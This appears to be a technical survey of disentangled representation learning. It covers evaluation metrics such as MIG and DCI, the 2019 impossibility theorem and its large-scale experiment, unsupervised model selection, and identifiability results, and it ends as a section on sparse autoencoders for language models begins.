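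Traversals usually start from a few pictures in one trained network, so they are weak evidence of how reliable a method is. On 3D Shapes, a dataset of rendered scenes with six known factors, Kim and Mnih's best beta-VAE and FactorVAE both separated the factors, but across many random starts both methods struggled with shape and size. A fair comparison of methods would require inspecting traversals for many pictures, random starts and stages of training, which is slow and subjective.

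### Three ways to score a code

Higgins and colleagues proposed the first widely used disentanglement score. They generated pairs of pictures that shared one factor, such as size, and differed at random in the others. They averaged the absolute differences between the two pictures' codes over many pairs and trained a linear classifier to predict the shared factor from these averages. On dSprites, the beta-VAE scored 99.2 percent, the ordinary VAE 61.6 percent and InfoGAN 73.5 percent. The first ten principal components scored 84.9 percent, which should have been a warning that a high score did not guarantee disentanglement, since principal components do not generally correspond to separate factors.

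Kim and Mnih found a more serious flaw in the metric when a beta-VAE that ignored rotation entirely scored 100 percent. Its three active dimensions tracked horizontal position, vertical position and size. When all three differed between the two pictures, the classifier could identify rotation as the shared factor by elimination.

Their replacement, the FactorVAE score, works as follows:

1. Choose a factor and generate a batch of pictures in which it is constant and the others vary.
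2. Encode the pictures and divide each dimension by its standard deviation over the whole dataset.
3. Find the dimension that varies least within the batch.
4. Guess the factor from that dimension alone, using whichever factor most often goes with it.

The score is the share of correct guesses. Guessing a factor by elimination no longer works, because every factor needs a dimension that stays constant when the factor does.

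The mutual information gap (MIG) of Chen and colleagues asks whether one dimension knows much more about a factor than any other does. For each factor vₖ, let I₁ and I₂ be the highest and second-highest mutual information that any single dimension has with it, and H(vₖ) its entropy, the uncertainty about its value. Then

MIG = average over factors of (I₁ − I₂)/H(vₖ).

A factor scores 1 if one dimension determines it completely and no other dimension contains information about it, and 0 if the two dimensions with the most information about it contain equal amounts.

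Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, preferred three separate scores, known together as DCI. They train a model to predict each factor from the code and record the importance of each dimension i for predicting each factor j as a number Rᵢⱼ.

- Disentanglement asks whether each dimension serves only one factor. Dividing Rᵢⱼ by the total for dimension i gives shares Pᵢⱼ, and the dimension's score is 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log_K Pᵢⱼ, where K is the number of factors. With two factors, shares of 1 and 0 give a score of 1, shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.53, and equal shares give 0. The overall score weights each dimension by its importance.
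- Completeness applies the same calculation to each factor, and asks whether a single dimension captures it.
- Informativeness is the error in predicting the factors, so lower is better.

An artificial example shows how the scores differ. Suppose pictures of a heart vary in position, with four equally likely values, and in rotation, with equally likely values of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The table compares four noise-free codes, assuming a predictor flexible enough to extract all the information in each one.

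| Code | FactorVAE score | MIG | Disentanglement | Completeness | Factors it can predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position; rotation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Both |
| Position; cosine and sine of rotation | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.68 | Both |
| Position; an unused dimension | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 for position | Position |
| Position + rotation; position − rotation | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | Both |

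The code with a cosine and a sine gets a perfect FactorVAE score, because both of those dimensions stay still when the rotation does. But they are equally informative about the rotation, so the gap for rotation is 0 and the MIG falls to 0.50. The code that has lost the rotation altogether gets the same MIG. It also has perfect disentanglement, because its only active dimension serves a single factor. The mixed code has lost nothing, but the scores for separation are all as low as they can be. (With two factors, guessing at random gives a FactorVAE score of 0.50.)

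Researchers disagree about whether the second code deserves a lower score. Chen and colleagues argue that if one dimension reliably captures a factor, no other dimension needs to. Eastwood and Williams point out that an angle does not fit on a single line, since 359 degrees and 1 degree are almost the same direction but would lie at opposite ends. A VAE with the usual prior therefore cannot be expected to store rotation in one number, and the two rotation dimensions that Higgins and colleagues found are a sensible solution. *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (2019) reports that researchers agree that each dimension should track only one factor, but disagree about whether each factor should have only one dimension.

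### When the scores disagree on trained networks

Trained networks show similar disagreements. Chen and colleagues trained 200 beta-VAEs on dSprites and looked for the model on which the MIG and the Higgins score differed most. That model ranked above 75 percent of the others on the Higgins score but above only 26 percent on the MIG. Only size had a clean dimension. The position dimensions mixed horizontal and vertical movement, and two dimensions rotated the shape in opposite directions. The low MIG ranking was the more accurate assessment of this model, mainly because its position dimensions were mixed.

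On 3D Shapes, *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) reports that FactorVAE averaged 0.80 on the FactorVAE score, 0.75 on DCI disentanglement and only 0.07 on MIG. The best model also depended on the score. DIP-VAE-II, another VAE variant, came first on the FactorVAE score and DCI disentanglement, while the beta-VAE came first on MIG with just 0.17. These are averages over three random starts, so small differences mean little, but the gap between 0.80 and 0.07 is too large to dismiss as chance.

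Models that look well disentangled can also score well below MIG's maximum of 1. The best models that Chen and colleagues trained on dSprites, for example, scored only 0.53 and 0.50. Part of the shortfall arises because a square looks the same after a 90-degree turn, so no code can distinguish the two orientations.

DCI scores depend on which model makes the predictions. Eastwood and Williams generated 200,000 images of a teapot that varied in colour and viewing angle, and trained several networks on about 143,000 of them. With a linear predictor, the ordinary VAE scored 0.67 for disentanglement and the beta-VAE 0.66. With a random forest, which combines many decision trees, the VAE scored 0.86 and the beta-VAE moved ahead with 0.90. InfoGAN scored highest with both predictors, at 0.75 and 0.91, although it had done badly on dSprites.

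Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, tested the scores on artificial codes with deliberate faults. DCI disentanglement stayed perfect when a code had lost nine of ten factors, as it does for the missing rotation in the table. It fell when the true factors were correlated, even if the code had recovered all of them. Of the three parts of DCI, many papers report only disentanglement. *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026) and *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* (2026) both do this, but they also report the FactorVAE score, which falls when a factor is missing.

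All these scores require knowing the true factors, and the FactorVAE score also requires pictures in which one factor stays constant while the others vary. Because unsupervised disentangling is most useful when the factors have not been recorded, Kim and Mnih called for a reliable score that does not need them. In their own experiments on celebrity photographs, they could only judge disentanglement by inspecting latent traversals.

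## The 2019 impossibility theorem and the test of 12,000 models

By 2018, several methods related to the beta-VAE appeared to separate factors of variation without labels. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved that no method can recover the true factors of arbitrary data from the data alone. They also trained more than 12,000 networks to test how reliably the leading methods worked on standard test images. The results depended heavily on the random starting point, and they found no dependable way to identify the networks that separated the factors well without using labels.

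### Rotating the factors without changing the pictures

Suppose a program draws hearts from two factors, position z₁ and size z₂, and picks each independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The probability density of a pair is

p(z₁, z₂) = (1/2π) e^(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2).

Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives two new numbers:

a = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and b = (z₁ + z₂)/√2.

A rotation does not change a point's distance from the origin, so a² + b² = z₁² + z₂². Since the density depends only on that distance, a and b are also independent and follow the same bell curve as z₁ and z₂. But each mixes both factors, so increasing the position by 1 without changing the size raises both a and b by about 0.71.

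A second program could pick a and b from their bell curves, compute z₁ = (a + b)/√2 and z₂ = (b − a)/√2, and draw the same heart. The two programs produce the same pictures equally often, although they start from different factors.

Most distributions do change under rotation. If two factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, their possible values fill a square, and rotating the square tilts it. Locatello and colleagues avoid this problem by converting the factors to bell curves first:

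1. Replace each factor's value with the probability that the factor is no larger than that value. The results are spread evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each result with the point on the standard bell curve that has the same probability below it.
3. Rotate.
4. Undo step 2, then step 1.

Step 1 changes nothing if the factors are already spread evenly between 0 and 1. The pair (0.5, 0.5) becomes (0, 0), stays there under rotation, and comes back as (0.5, 0.5). The pair (0.9, 0.5) becomes (1.28, 0), rotates to (0.91, 0.91), and comes back as (0.82, 0.82). Changing only the first original factor therefore changes both of the new ones.

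The theorem states this for any number of factors d greater than 1. If the factors are independent, with density p(z) = ∏p(zᵢ), there are infinitely many one-to-one maps f from the possible factor values onto themselves such that

- P(z ≤ u) = P(f(z) ≤ u) for every u, so the new factors have the same distribution as the old ones;
- ∂fᵢ(u)/∂uⱼ ≠ 0 for every i and j, almost everywhere, so a small change to any old factor changes every new one.

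The proof builds each map as

f(u) = g⁻¹(h⁻¹(A h(g(u)))),

where g performs step 1, h performs step 2, and A is a rotation or reflection matrix with no zero entries. With two factors, any angle that is not a multiple of 90 degrees gives such a matrix, so there are infinitely many maps.

### What the theorem rules out

Suppose a method has learned a code with one number for position and one for size. The code is perfectly disentangled if the first program drew the pictures, but entangled if the second one did. The method receives only the pictures, which are the same in both cases, so it cannot determine which program drew them. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) stress in *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that even unlimited data would not help.

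Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen had already shown in 1999 that independent sources generally cannot be recovered after an unrestricted nonlinear mixing. The proof of the 2019 theorem also gives an explicit way to construct alternative factors that are completely entangled with the originals. The theorem covers only independent factors, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones.

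The theorem allows any process for turning factors into pictures, so it does not show that disentangling must fail on real data. Actual pictures may have structure that suits a particular method. Rolínek and colleagues showed that the beta-VAE tends to learn latent variables whose effects on the picture are perpendicular and differ in strength. If position and size affect the picture in this way, a beta-VAE can learn z₁ and z₂ rather than a and b, even though both pairs fit the data equally well.

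But the beta-VAE would have the same preference if a and b were the true factors, and then it would be wrong. Success therefore requires an assumption in the model that favours some solutions over others, and an assumption about the data that the favoured solutions are the true ones.

### Training 12,600 networks

The experiment tested how well the assumptions in existing methods worked in practice. Locatello and colleagues compared six methods: beta-VAE, FactorVAE, beta-TCVAE, AnnealedVAE and two versions of DIP-VAE. AnnealedVAE gradually lets the code hold more information, and both versions of DIP-VAE penalise correlations between latent dimensions. The seven data sets were dSprites, three variants of it with coloured shapes or busier backgrounds, and three collections of images of 3D objects. For each method and data set, they tried six penalty strengths with 50 random seeds each. A seed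 fixes the random choices in training, including the network's starting weights. In total they trained 6 × 7 × 6 × 50 = 12,600 networks, about two and a half years of work for a single graphics processor.

No method was consistently best on the six label-based scores, which included the FactorVAE score, MIG and DCI disentanglement. The training objective explained 37 percent of the variance in scores, on average. The objective and penalty strength together explained 59 percent, and the remaining 41 percent was due to the random seed. A lucky run with a poor penalty strength often beat an unlucky run with a good one.

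The results behind these averages differ greatly between data sets. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) extended the study to more than 14,000 networks and eight data sets in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. For MIG, objective and strength together explained 89 percent of the variance on SmallNORB, a collection of toy photographs, but 71 percent on dSprites and only 29 percent on its noisy variant. The seed's influence therefore ranged from minor to dominant, depending on the setting.

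The percentages also depend on what the researchers chose to vary. They fixed the six strengths in advance, so some methods might have done better with other strengths. All the networks had the same convolutional design and ten latent dimensions. They were trained on batches of 64 pictures. Beta-TCVAE was originally tested with batches of 2,048, although smaller batches made little difference in those tests. Almost all the images were artificial, with a few independent factors whose values were equally common. Real data rarely have these properties, so the methods may well be less reliable on them.

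### Sampled codes and mean codes

During training, a VAE's decoder receives codes drawn at random from the encoder's bell curves, but afterwards researchers usually use the means of those curves as the picture's code. Locatello and colleagues found that, for several methods, stronger penalties made the sampled dimensions more nearly independent, as intended, but made the means more dependent on one another. One version of DIP-VAE avoided this because it penalises correlations between the means directly.

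*Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2020) explains how this can happen. In its example, one dimension's mean follows a bell curve with variance 1, and the other dimension's mean is always a tenth of it. Either mean determines the other, so the total correlation between the means, the measure of dependence that FactorVAE penalises, is infinite. The encoder then adds noise with variance 0.01 to the first dimension and 1 to the second. The second dimension is nearly inactive, and its noise hides most of its dependence on the first. The correlation between the samples is therefore only 0.1/1.01 ≈ 0.10, and their total correlation is about 0.005 nats.

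Trained networks show the same pattern. In *Unifying Latent Collapse Metrics*, Clapham, Bonheme and Grzes (2026) found average correlations of about 0.03 to 0.04 between the means of active dimensions, compared with 0.17 to 0.23 for inactive ones. Much of the dependence that Locatello and colleagues measured may therefore come from dimensions that the decoder does not use, and so be less damaging than it first appears.

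Shut-down dimensions can still mislead someone interpreting the code. Clapham and colleagues trained a beta-VAE with 128 latent dimensions on dSprites, and 118 of them shut down. Adding the rescaled means of these 118 to a classifier's inputs, alongside the active dimensions, improved its accuracy by 7 percentage points for size and 18 to 22 for position. A linear probe could therefore find a factor in dimensions where a latent traversal would show almost nothing.

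### Do disentangled codes need fewer labels?

Researchers had hoped that a disentangled code would let a classifier learn from fewer labelled examples. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the true factors from each network's code, and computed

efficiency = (accuracy with 100 labelled examples) / (accuracy with 10,000).

A code that gives 72 percent accuracy with 100 examples and 90 percent with 10,000 has an efficiency of 0.8. Networks with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher efficiency. They tended to have higher accuracy on the dSprites variants, but that may be because some of the scores partly measure how much information the code contains.

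The ratio is an imperfect test, since a code that is nearly useless with any number of examples can have an efficiency close to 1, as Locatello and colleagues saw with some AnnealedVAE networks. Disentangling also has little chance to help on this task, because a classifier can often extract a factor from a mixture of dimensions, as the linear probe did with the entangled code for hearts. Locatello and colleagues also cautioned that networks that disentangle more reliably might give a different result.

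Their 2020 extension was more positive about other uses. It cited *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?*, in which models using disentangled codes learned faster on puzzles about how factors change across a series of images. It also cited work on fairness, in which disentangling helped limit the influence of an unrecorded sensitive attribute. Both tasks depend on how the code arranges its information as well as how much it contains.

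### Choosing a network without labels

Because the seed matters so much, anyone using these methods has to train several networks and choose one. They could use labels to compute a disentanglement score for each network. But Locatello and colleagues argue that a method that needs labels for this step is no longer unsupervised and should be compared with methods that also use labels in training.

No penalty strength worked well in all cases. Quantities available without labels, such as the reconstruction error and the total correlation of the samples, were not consistently related to the disentanglement scores.

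The remaining option was to tune a method on a labeled data set and transfer the settings to an unlabeled one. In each of 10,000 trials, the researchers found the objective and strength that did best for one seed, score and data set. They then compared a network with these settings but a different seed to a randomly chosen network. The table shows how often the transferred settings did at least as well. Choosing settings at random would give about 50 percent.

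| Where the settings were tested | 2019 study | 2020 extension |
|---|---|---|
| Same score, same data set | 80.7% | 81.9% |
| Different score, same data set | 62.6% | 62.1% |
| Same score, different data set | 59.3% | 59.6% |
| Different score, different data set | 54.9% | 52.7% |

The first row uses labels from the data set of interest, so it does not test choosing settings without labels. Even with labels, the chosen settings did worse than a randomly chosen network in almost a fifth of the trials. When both the score and the data set changed, transfer was little better than guessing, although settings carried over well between dSprites and its coloured variant.

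Part of the reason is that the scores disagree. In the extension, a FactorVAE and a DIP-VAE trained on the same 3D scenes looked about equally disentangled in latent traversals. The FactorVAE had twice the MIG (0.66 versus 0.33) but lower DCI disentanglement (0.77 versus 0.94). The best settings for one score may therefore be poor for another.

### Looking for networks that agree

The main reply came from researchers at DeepMind, where the beta-VAE originated. In *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019) proposed comparing the trained networks with one another. They argued that disentangled representations are alike, while entangled ones differ from one another. If the biases of a VAE favour one disentangled solution, the networks that reach it should learn matching representations, apart from the order and sign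 of their dimensions.

Their method, Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR), works as follows:

1. Train many networks with the same settings and different seeds.
2. For each pair of networks, measure the similarity between every dimension of one and every dimension of the other, ignoring signs and leaving out dimensions that have shut down.
3. Give each dimension the score (largest similarity)² / (sum of its similarities), and average these over both networks.
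4. Take the median of a network's results across its comparisons.

If correlation is the measure of similarity and two networks both have one dimension for position and one for size, each dimension has similarities of 1 and 0 to the other network's dimensions and scores 1. If the second network's code is rotated by 45 degrees, the similarities are both 0.71, and the score falls to 0.5/1.41 ≈ 0.35.

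Duan and colleagues tested UDR on networks that Locatello and colleagues had already trained on dSprites and 3D Shapes. The average rank correlation between UDR and four label-based scores was 0.54, or 0.60 when they compared networks across all settings. The label-based scores correlated only slightly better with one another, at 0.67 on average. UDR is therefore useful for finding promising settings, but with correlations of this size, it could easily pick the wrong network.

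UDR also does not favour one description of the data over an equally good one. Colour, for example, can be broken down into hue and saturation or into amounts of red, green and blue. Only the version used in the labels scores highly on a label-based measure, whereas any version that the networks consistently learn scores highly on UDR.

UDR also has weaknesses. A single good network among bad ones gets a low score because its representation doesn't match the others. A network that leaves out some factors may score higher than one that captures them all. More fundamentally, agreement shows that a solution is reproducible, but a reproducible solution can still be wrong. If every network learned z₁ and z₂ when the real factors were a and b, UDR would rate them all highly. The theorem limits any rule that uses only pictures to choose networks, just as it limits training.

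Work from 2025 and 2026 has not solved the problem of selecting models without labels. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) used UDR to choose settings, but still describes such selection as "notoriously difficult". *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders* (2025) calls it "a significant open problem" and tuned its models with the true factors wherever these were available, including with MIG for the beta-VAE and FactorVAE. *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (2025), a benchmark for sequential data such as video, automatically matches latent dimensions to factors, but needs labels to do so. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (June 2026) accepts the theorem and seeks a unique solution by assuming that the factors have perpendicular effects on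 the data.

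## What makes latent factors recoverable

Latent factors are identifiable when the data and stated assumptions determine them uniquely, apart from harmless changes such as reordering or rescaling. The 2019 impossibility theorem showed that independent factors are not identifiable without further assumptions. The methods below either add information to each observation or restrict how the factors can affect the data.

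### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) separates mixed signals into independent sources. In the usual example, two people talk in a room with two microphones, and each microphone records a different weighted sum of their voices. This can be written as x = As, where x contains the recordings, s contains the sources, and A is an unknown matrix of weights. ICA can recover the sources, up to order, sign and scale, if at most one of them is Gaussian.

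Independent component analysis (ICA) first whitens the data, rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction. After that, only a rotation or reflection is unknown. ICA then finds the rotation whose outputs have distributions least like a bell curve, because a sum of independent quantities is usually closer to a bell curve than the quantities themselves.

If two independent sources are each −1 or 1 with equal probability, the average fourth power of each is 1. Their mixture (s₁ + s₂)/√2 is 0 half the time and ±1.41 otherwise, so its average fourth power is 2. A Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 has an average fourth power of 3, so by this measure the original sources are further from Gaussian than the mixture is. If both sources were Gaussian, every rotation would give 3, and ICA could not identify the correct one.

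If the mixing can be any smooth nonlinear function, independence is no longer enough to recover the factors. Given two observed numbers, x₁ and x₂, we can replace x₁ with its percentile among all observations, and x₂ with its percentile among observations that have the same x₁. The two percentiles are independent whatever process produced the data. But the first is only a rescaled x₁, so in image data a single pixel could count as an "independent component".

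### Adding an environment label

Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, made the factors identifiable by using an extra observed variable, u, such as the time of a recording, a class label or the environment where the data were collected. The factors must be independent for any given value of u, but their distributions must differ between values.

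The heart pictures from the impossibility theorem show why this helps. With position z₁ and size z₂, the rotated alternatives a = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and b = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 have the covariance

Cov(a, b) = (Var z₁ − Var z₂)/2.

In one environment, position and size both have variance 1. The variables a and b, obtained by rotating these factors 45 degrees, then have covariance 0, and nothing distinguishes them from the true factors. In a second environment, position has variance 4 and size still has variance 1, so the covariance of a and b is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5. Since a and b are not independent there, they cannot be the true factors.

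The identifiable variational autoencoder (iVAE) builds this requirement into a VAE. It replaces the fixed prior with one that depends on u, and gives u to the encoder as well. The objective becomes

L = E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x,u)‖p(z|u)), with p(z|u) = ∏p(zᵢ|u).

A network learns how the prior for each factor changes with u. The proof that this recovers the factors relies on three main assumptions, along with some smoothness conditions:

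- Different factor values produce different observations, apart from added noise whose distribution is known.
- Given u, the factors are independent. Each follows a distribution from the exponential family, which includes the bell curve, and u can alter k of its parameters.
- With n factors, there are at least nk + 1 values of u, and the parameters change in sufficiently different ways across them.

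If only the variances of two factors change, then n = 2 and k = 1, so the theorem requires three environments. The example's two environments rule out the rotation but are too few to meet this condition. Adding a third with variances (1, 4) would meet it, but adding one with variances (9, 1) would not, because the size would then have the same distribution in all three.

Even when the assumptions hold, the order of the factors is arbitrary, and the model may stretch or flip each one separately. However, if the factors are Gaussian and only their means change, rotated factors fit the data equally well, however many environments there are. For example, moving the mean position from 0 to 3 shifts the means of the rotated coordinates a and b by 2.12 each, but a and b are still independent within each environment.

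Khemakhem and colleagues tested recovery with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). The MCC is the average absolute correlation between learned dimensions and true factors, matched one-to-one to make that average as high as possible. The true factors score 1. The fully mixed pair a and b still scores 0.71 when the factors are independent and vary equally, so a score well above zero does not imply that the factors have been separated. The iVAE scored above 0.95 on artificial data that met the assumptions. The researchers later corrected their treatment of discrete data, so the guarantee is safest for continuous measurements.

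Finding enough environments can be difficult. *Synergy between sufficient changes and sparse mixing procedure for disentangled representation learning* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of changes needed by also assuming sparse mixing, meaning that each factor affects only some of the observed variables. Real data often violate that assumption to some extent, but sparse mixing and changes between environments can compensate for each other, so neither has to be as strong as it would alone.

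### Pairs that differ in a few factors

Two nearby frames of a video often show the same scene with only a few factors changed, and such pairs can serve as weak supervision. In *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019) analysed when weak supervision, including pairs matched on a factor, is enough to guarantee disentanglement. In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) proved that a learner can disentangle the factors from such pairs without knowing which ones changed, provided it knows how many did.

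Pairs also rule out the rotation. When only the heart's position changes, both a and b change, so a model that must represent the change in each such pair with one latent variable cannot use a and b as its latent variables.

The theorem assumes independent, continuous factors and a smooth, reversible process for turning them into pictures. The pairs must also isolate every factor, meaning that for each one there must be two possible sets of unchanged factors that have only that factor in common. If the factors are position, size and colour, for instance, one pair might share position and size and another position and colour, which isolates position.

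This condition is not met when only one of five factors changes in each pair, because four factors are then unchanged and any two sets of four have at least three in common. The theorem therefore does not cover this case, although sparse changes worked best in the experiments.

The practical method, Ada-GVAE, also estimates how many factors changed:

1. Encode both pictures with a VAE.
2. For each latent dimension, compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two pictures' distributions.
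3. Treat the dimension as shared if its divergence is below the midpoint between the largest and smallest divergences.
4. Average the two distributions in each shared dimension, then decode both pictures and train as for a beta-VAE.

If the divergences are 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 and 3.0, the midpoint between the smallest and largest is 1.55, so only the last dimension counts as changed. The averaging gives both pictures the same value in each of the other three dimensions.

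Locatello and colleagues trained 6,000 networks on pairs from five data sets and compared them with 9,000 unsupervised ones. Ada-GVAE consistently disentangled better than the unsupervised networks. It was competitive even when the researchers chose its networks by reconstruction error on the pairs but used labels to choose the best unsupervised networks. Selecting by reconstruction error therefore largely solves the problem of choosing a network without labels, at least when suitable pairs are available.

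However, the researchers made the pairs by resampling recorded factors, which ensured the right structure. In a real video, an object's position, its shadow and the lighting may all change at once. Sharma (2025), in *Towards Disentangled Representation Learning in Practice*, found some encouraging evidence that factors in natural video mostly change slightly and occasionally jump by a large amount, but still described real-world disentanglement as a challenge.

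### Restricting how factors affect the data

With single pictures and no extra variable, the assumptions have to concern the factors and their effects. In *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer assume functional orthogonality, meaning that small changes to different factors alter the data in perpendicular directions. If f turns factors into data, then at every point

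(∂f/∂zᵢ) · (∂f/∂zⱼ) = 0 for i ≠ j.

Moving a white bar slightly to the right on a black strip darkens pixels at its left edge and brightens pixels at its right edge, which we can write as (−1, 1). Widening the bar about its centre brightens both edges, or (1, 1). The dot product of these changes is −1 + 1 = 0, so centre and width have perpendicular effects. If we instead describe the bar by its left edge and width, moving the left edge still shifts the whole bar, but widening it changes only the right edge, or (0, 1), and the dot product is 1. Only the first description satisfies the assumption, although both make sense to people.

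The second condition is that any turning of these directions when several factors change together must already appear when the factors change one at a time. If both conditions hold, the factors are independent, and at most one is Gaussian, then the factors are identifiable up to their order and a separate rescaling of each. Linear ICA has the same limit on Gaussian factors.

The more surprising result allows the factors to be dependent, provided that every combination of their values is possible. Simon and colleagues illustrate this with the position of a ball on a field. Changes in horizontal and vertical position move the ball at right angles to each other, but so do changes in distance and direction from a central point. On a rectangular field, every horizontal position can occur with every vertical one, whereas the greatest possible distance depends on the direction, so only the horizontal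 and vertical coordinates meet the condition. On a field shaped like a slice of a ring, distance and direction would meet it instead.

A test of the theory used 720 normalizing flows trained on artificial data with three, six or nine factors. Ordinary flows fitted the data well but did not recover the factors. Flows with a penalty on non-perpendicular effects often came close to perfect recovery, and did about as well with dependent factors as with independent ones. The data were designed to satisfy the theory's assumptions.

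A second experiment resembled the full-covariance test of Rolínek and colleagues, but gave the beta-VAE's encoder an even more flexible distribution. Average DCI disentanglement fell from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites and from 0.53 to 0.18 on 3D Shapes. The drops support their explanation, but do not show that factors in photographs have perpendicular effects. Enforcing the condition efficiently on large networks is also an open problem.

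Jung and colleagues' compositional method also assumes that factors can combine freely. The set of possible codes is the product of the sets of possible values for each part, so any mixture of parts from different images should decode to a valid image. A collection of portraits without long-haired men would violate this assumption if hair length and gender were separate parts.

Their training applies two tests to each mixture. A frozen diffusion model, trained separately on the same data, checks whether the decoded image is realistic. The encoder must also turn that image back into a code closer to the mixture than to the codes of other images. Without the second test, the network could produce realistic images unrelated to the mixture.

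The evidence is experimental. On 3D Shapes, the method's DCI score was 0.84, compared with 0.72 for the best rival. On MPI3D, which contains photographs of a robot arm, the scores were 0.46 and 0.34. The results depended heavily on the mixing rule. In a separate test on 3D Shapes, where the factors are attributes, using the rule for objects reduced DCI from 0.89 to 0.13.

Jung and colleagues tried to transfer style between images of scenes that each combined several objects with one of four artistic styles. Their method produced the intended style 96.5 percent of the time, compared with 12.2 percent for the best competing method. They had reserved one part of their method's latent code for style, whereas for the competing methods they searched for the most suitable part after training.

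### Agreement between runs and agreement with the truth

The Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking of Duan and colleagues measures agreement between networks, not agreement with the true factors. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) name these properties separately in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*. Statistical identifiability means that repeated training gives the same representation, up to simple changes such as a rotation. Structural identifiability means that the representation matches the factors that produced the data.

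In symbols, let f and f′ be two trained encoders, u(x) the true factors behind input x, and h a permitted change, which may differ between the two lines. For some small error ε,

- statistical: ‖f(x) − h(f′(x))‖ ≤ ε;
- structural: ‖h(f(x)) − u(x)‖ ≤ ε.

Nelson and colleagues prove statistical identifiability under few assumptions. If two autoencoders produce the same reconstructions and their decoders preserve distances exactly, any two pictures are equally far apart in both codes, so the codes can differ only by a rotation, a reflection or a shift. If the decoders distort distances by a factor of up to 1 + L, the possible further mismatch grows in proportion to √(2L + L²). The square root is 0.14 for L = 0.01 and 0.46 for L = 0.1, so the guarantee weakens quickly as distortion increases.

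Linear ICA can remove the remaining rotation if the code's components are suitable. This suggests training an ordinary autoencoder, whitening its codes and applying ICA. The result also approximately matches the true factors under three further assumptions: the factors are independent and non-Gaussian, the process that turns them into data nearly preserves distances, and the autoencoder reconstructs the data perfectly.

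Across four image data sets, ICA raised an autoencoder's average modularity, which measures whether each dimension represents only one factor, from 0.39 to 0.65. A beta-VAE scored 0.59. But the autoencoder with ICA was worse at keeping each factor in a single dimension, scoring 0.40 to the beta-VAE's 0.55. Nelson and colleagues used labels to choose the training settings, so these are best-case results.

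ICA brought existing networks only partly into agreement. Applied separately to each network in independently trained pairs, including two copies of a small language model, it achieved 25 to 59 percent of the reduction in mismatch produced by a rotation chosen with access to both networks.

They also tried the recipe on a large network trained on microscope images of cells. Biologists want to detect the effect of switching off a gene, but images also differ between experimental plates for technical reasons, so they trained classifiers on some plates and tested them on others. For the gene MTOR, the probability of ranking an altered sample above an unaltered one rose from 0.663 to 0.690 with whitening and 0.705 with ICA. Whitening followed by a random rotation gave 0.679, so the choice of axes mattered. The gain is modest, and without a record of the true factors, the researchers cannot confirm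 that ICA recovered them.

### Problems with measuring recovery

Studies of identifiability often report the MCC, but Joshi and colleagues show that a high score can be misleading, for instance when the true factors are correlated. If z₁ and z₂ have equal variance, a code that stores 2z₁ + z₂ and z₁ + 2z₂ has an MCC of 0.89 when the factors are independent and 0.99 when their correlation is 0.9, although it mixes them just as much in both cases.

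The MCC can also be too high when a code loses information, because it scores only matched pairs. A code that stores one of ten factors perfectly and omits the rest gets 1.0. The score is too low when several dimensions represent one factor together. For example, if a code stores an angle as its sine and cosine, neither dimension correlates perfectly with the angle.

Another problem is that with many dimensions and few samples, some dimension will correlate with each factor by chance. In one test with half as many dimensions as samples, a code of random numbers scored 0.83. Joshi and colleagues therefore recommend using far more samples than dimensions and reporting a random code's score for comparison.

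These problems affect some of the results above more than others. Correlated factors could have inflated the MCC in the experiments on functional orthogonality, but the ordinary flows were subject to the same correlations and still scored poorly. Simon and colleagues also reported a second measure, based on the learned mapping, that was consistent with the MCC results.

Choosing the right list of factors can also be difficult. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a circuit whose temperature, resistance, current and voltage can all be measured. Temperature determines resistance, and current and resistance determine voltage, so a code with only temperature and current loses no information. When a missing factor depended on several others, none of the scores they tested reliably detected that nothing had been lost. They built all their codes by hand, so it is not yet clear how often trained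 networks cause these errors.

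## Sparse autoencoders on language models

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites the activations of a trained network as a combination of a few features from a large set. Since 2023, researchers have used SAEs mainly to interpret language models, whose neurons are often polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. SAE features are usually much easier to describe than neurons. Researchers disagree about how much the features reflect the language model rather than the SAE's size, settings and random seed.

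### Three features in two neurons

A common but disputed explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. According to this hypothesis, a network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap. Suppose a layer has two neurons and needs to represent three features: Arabic script, DNA sequences and computer code. It could space their directions 120 degrees apart:

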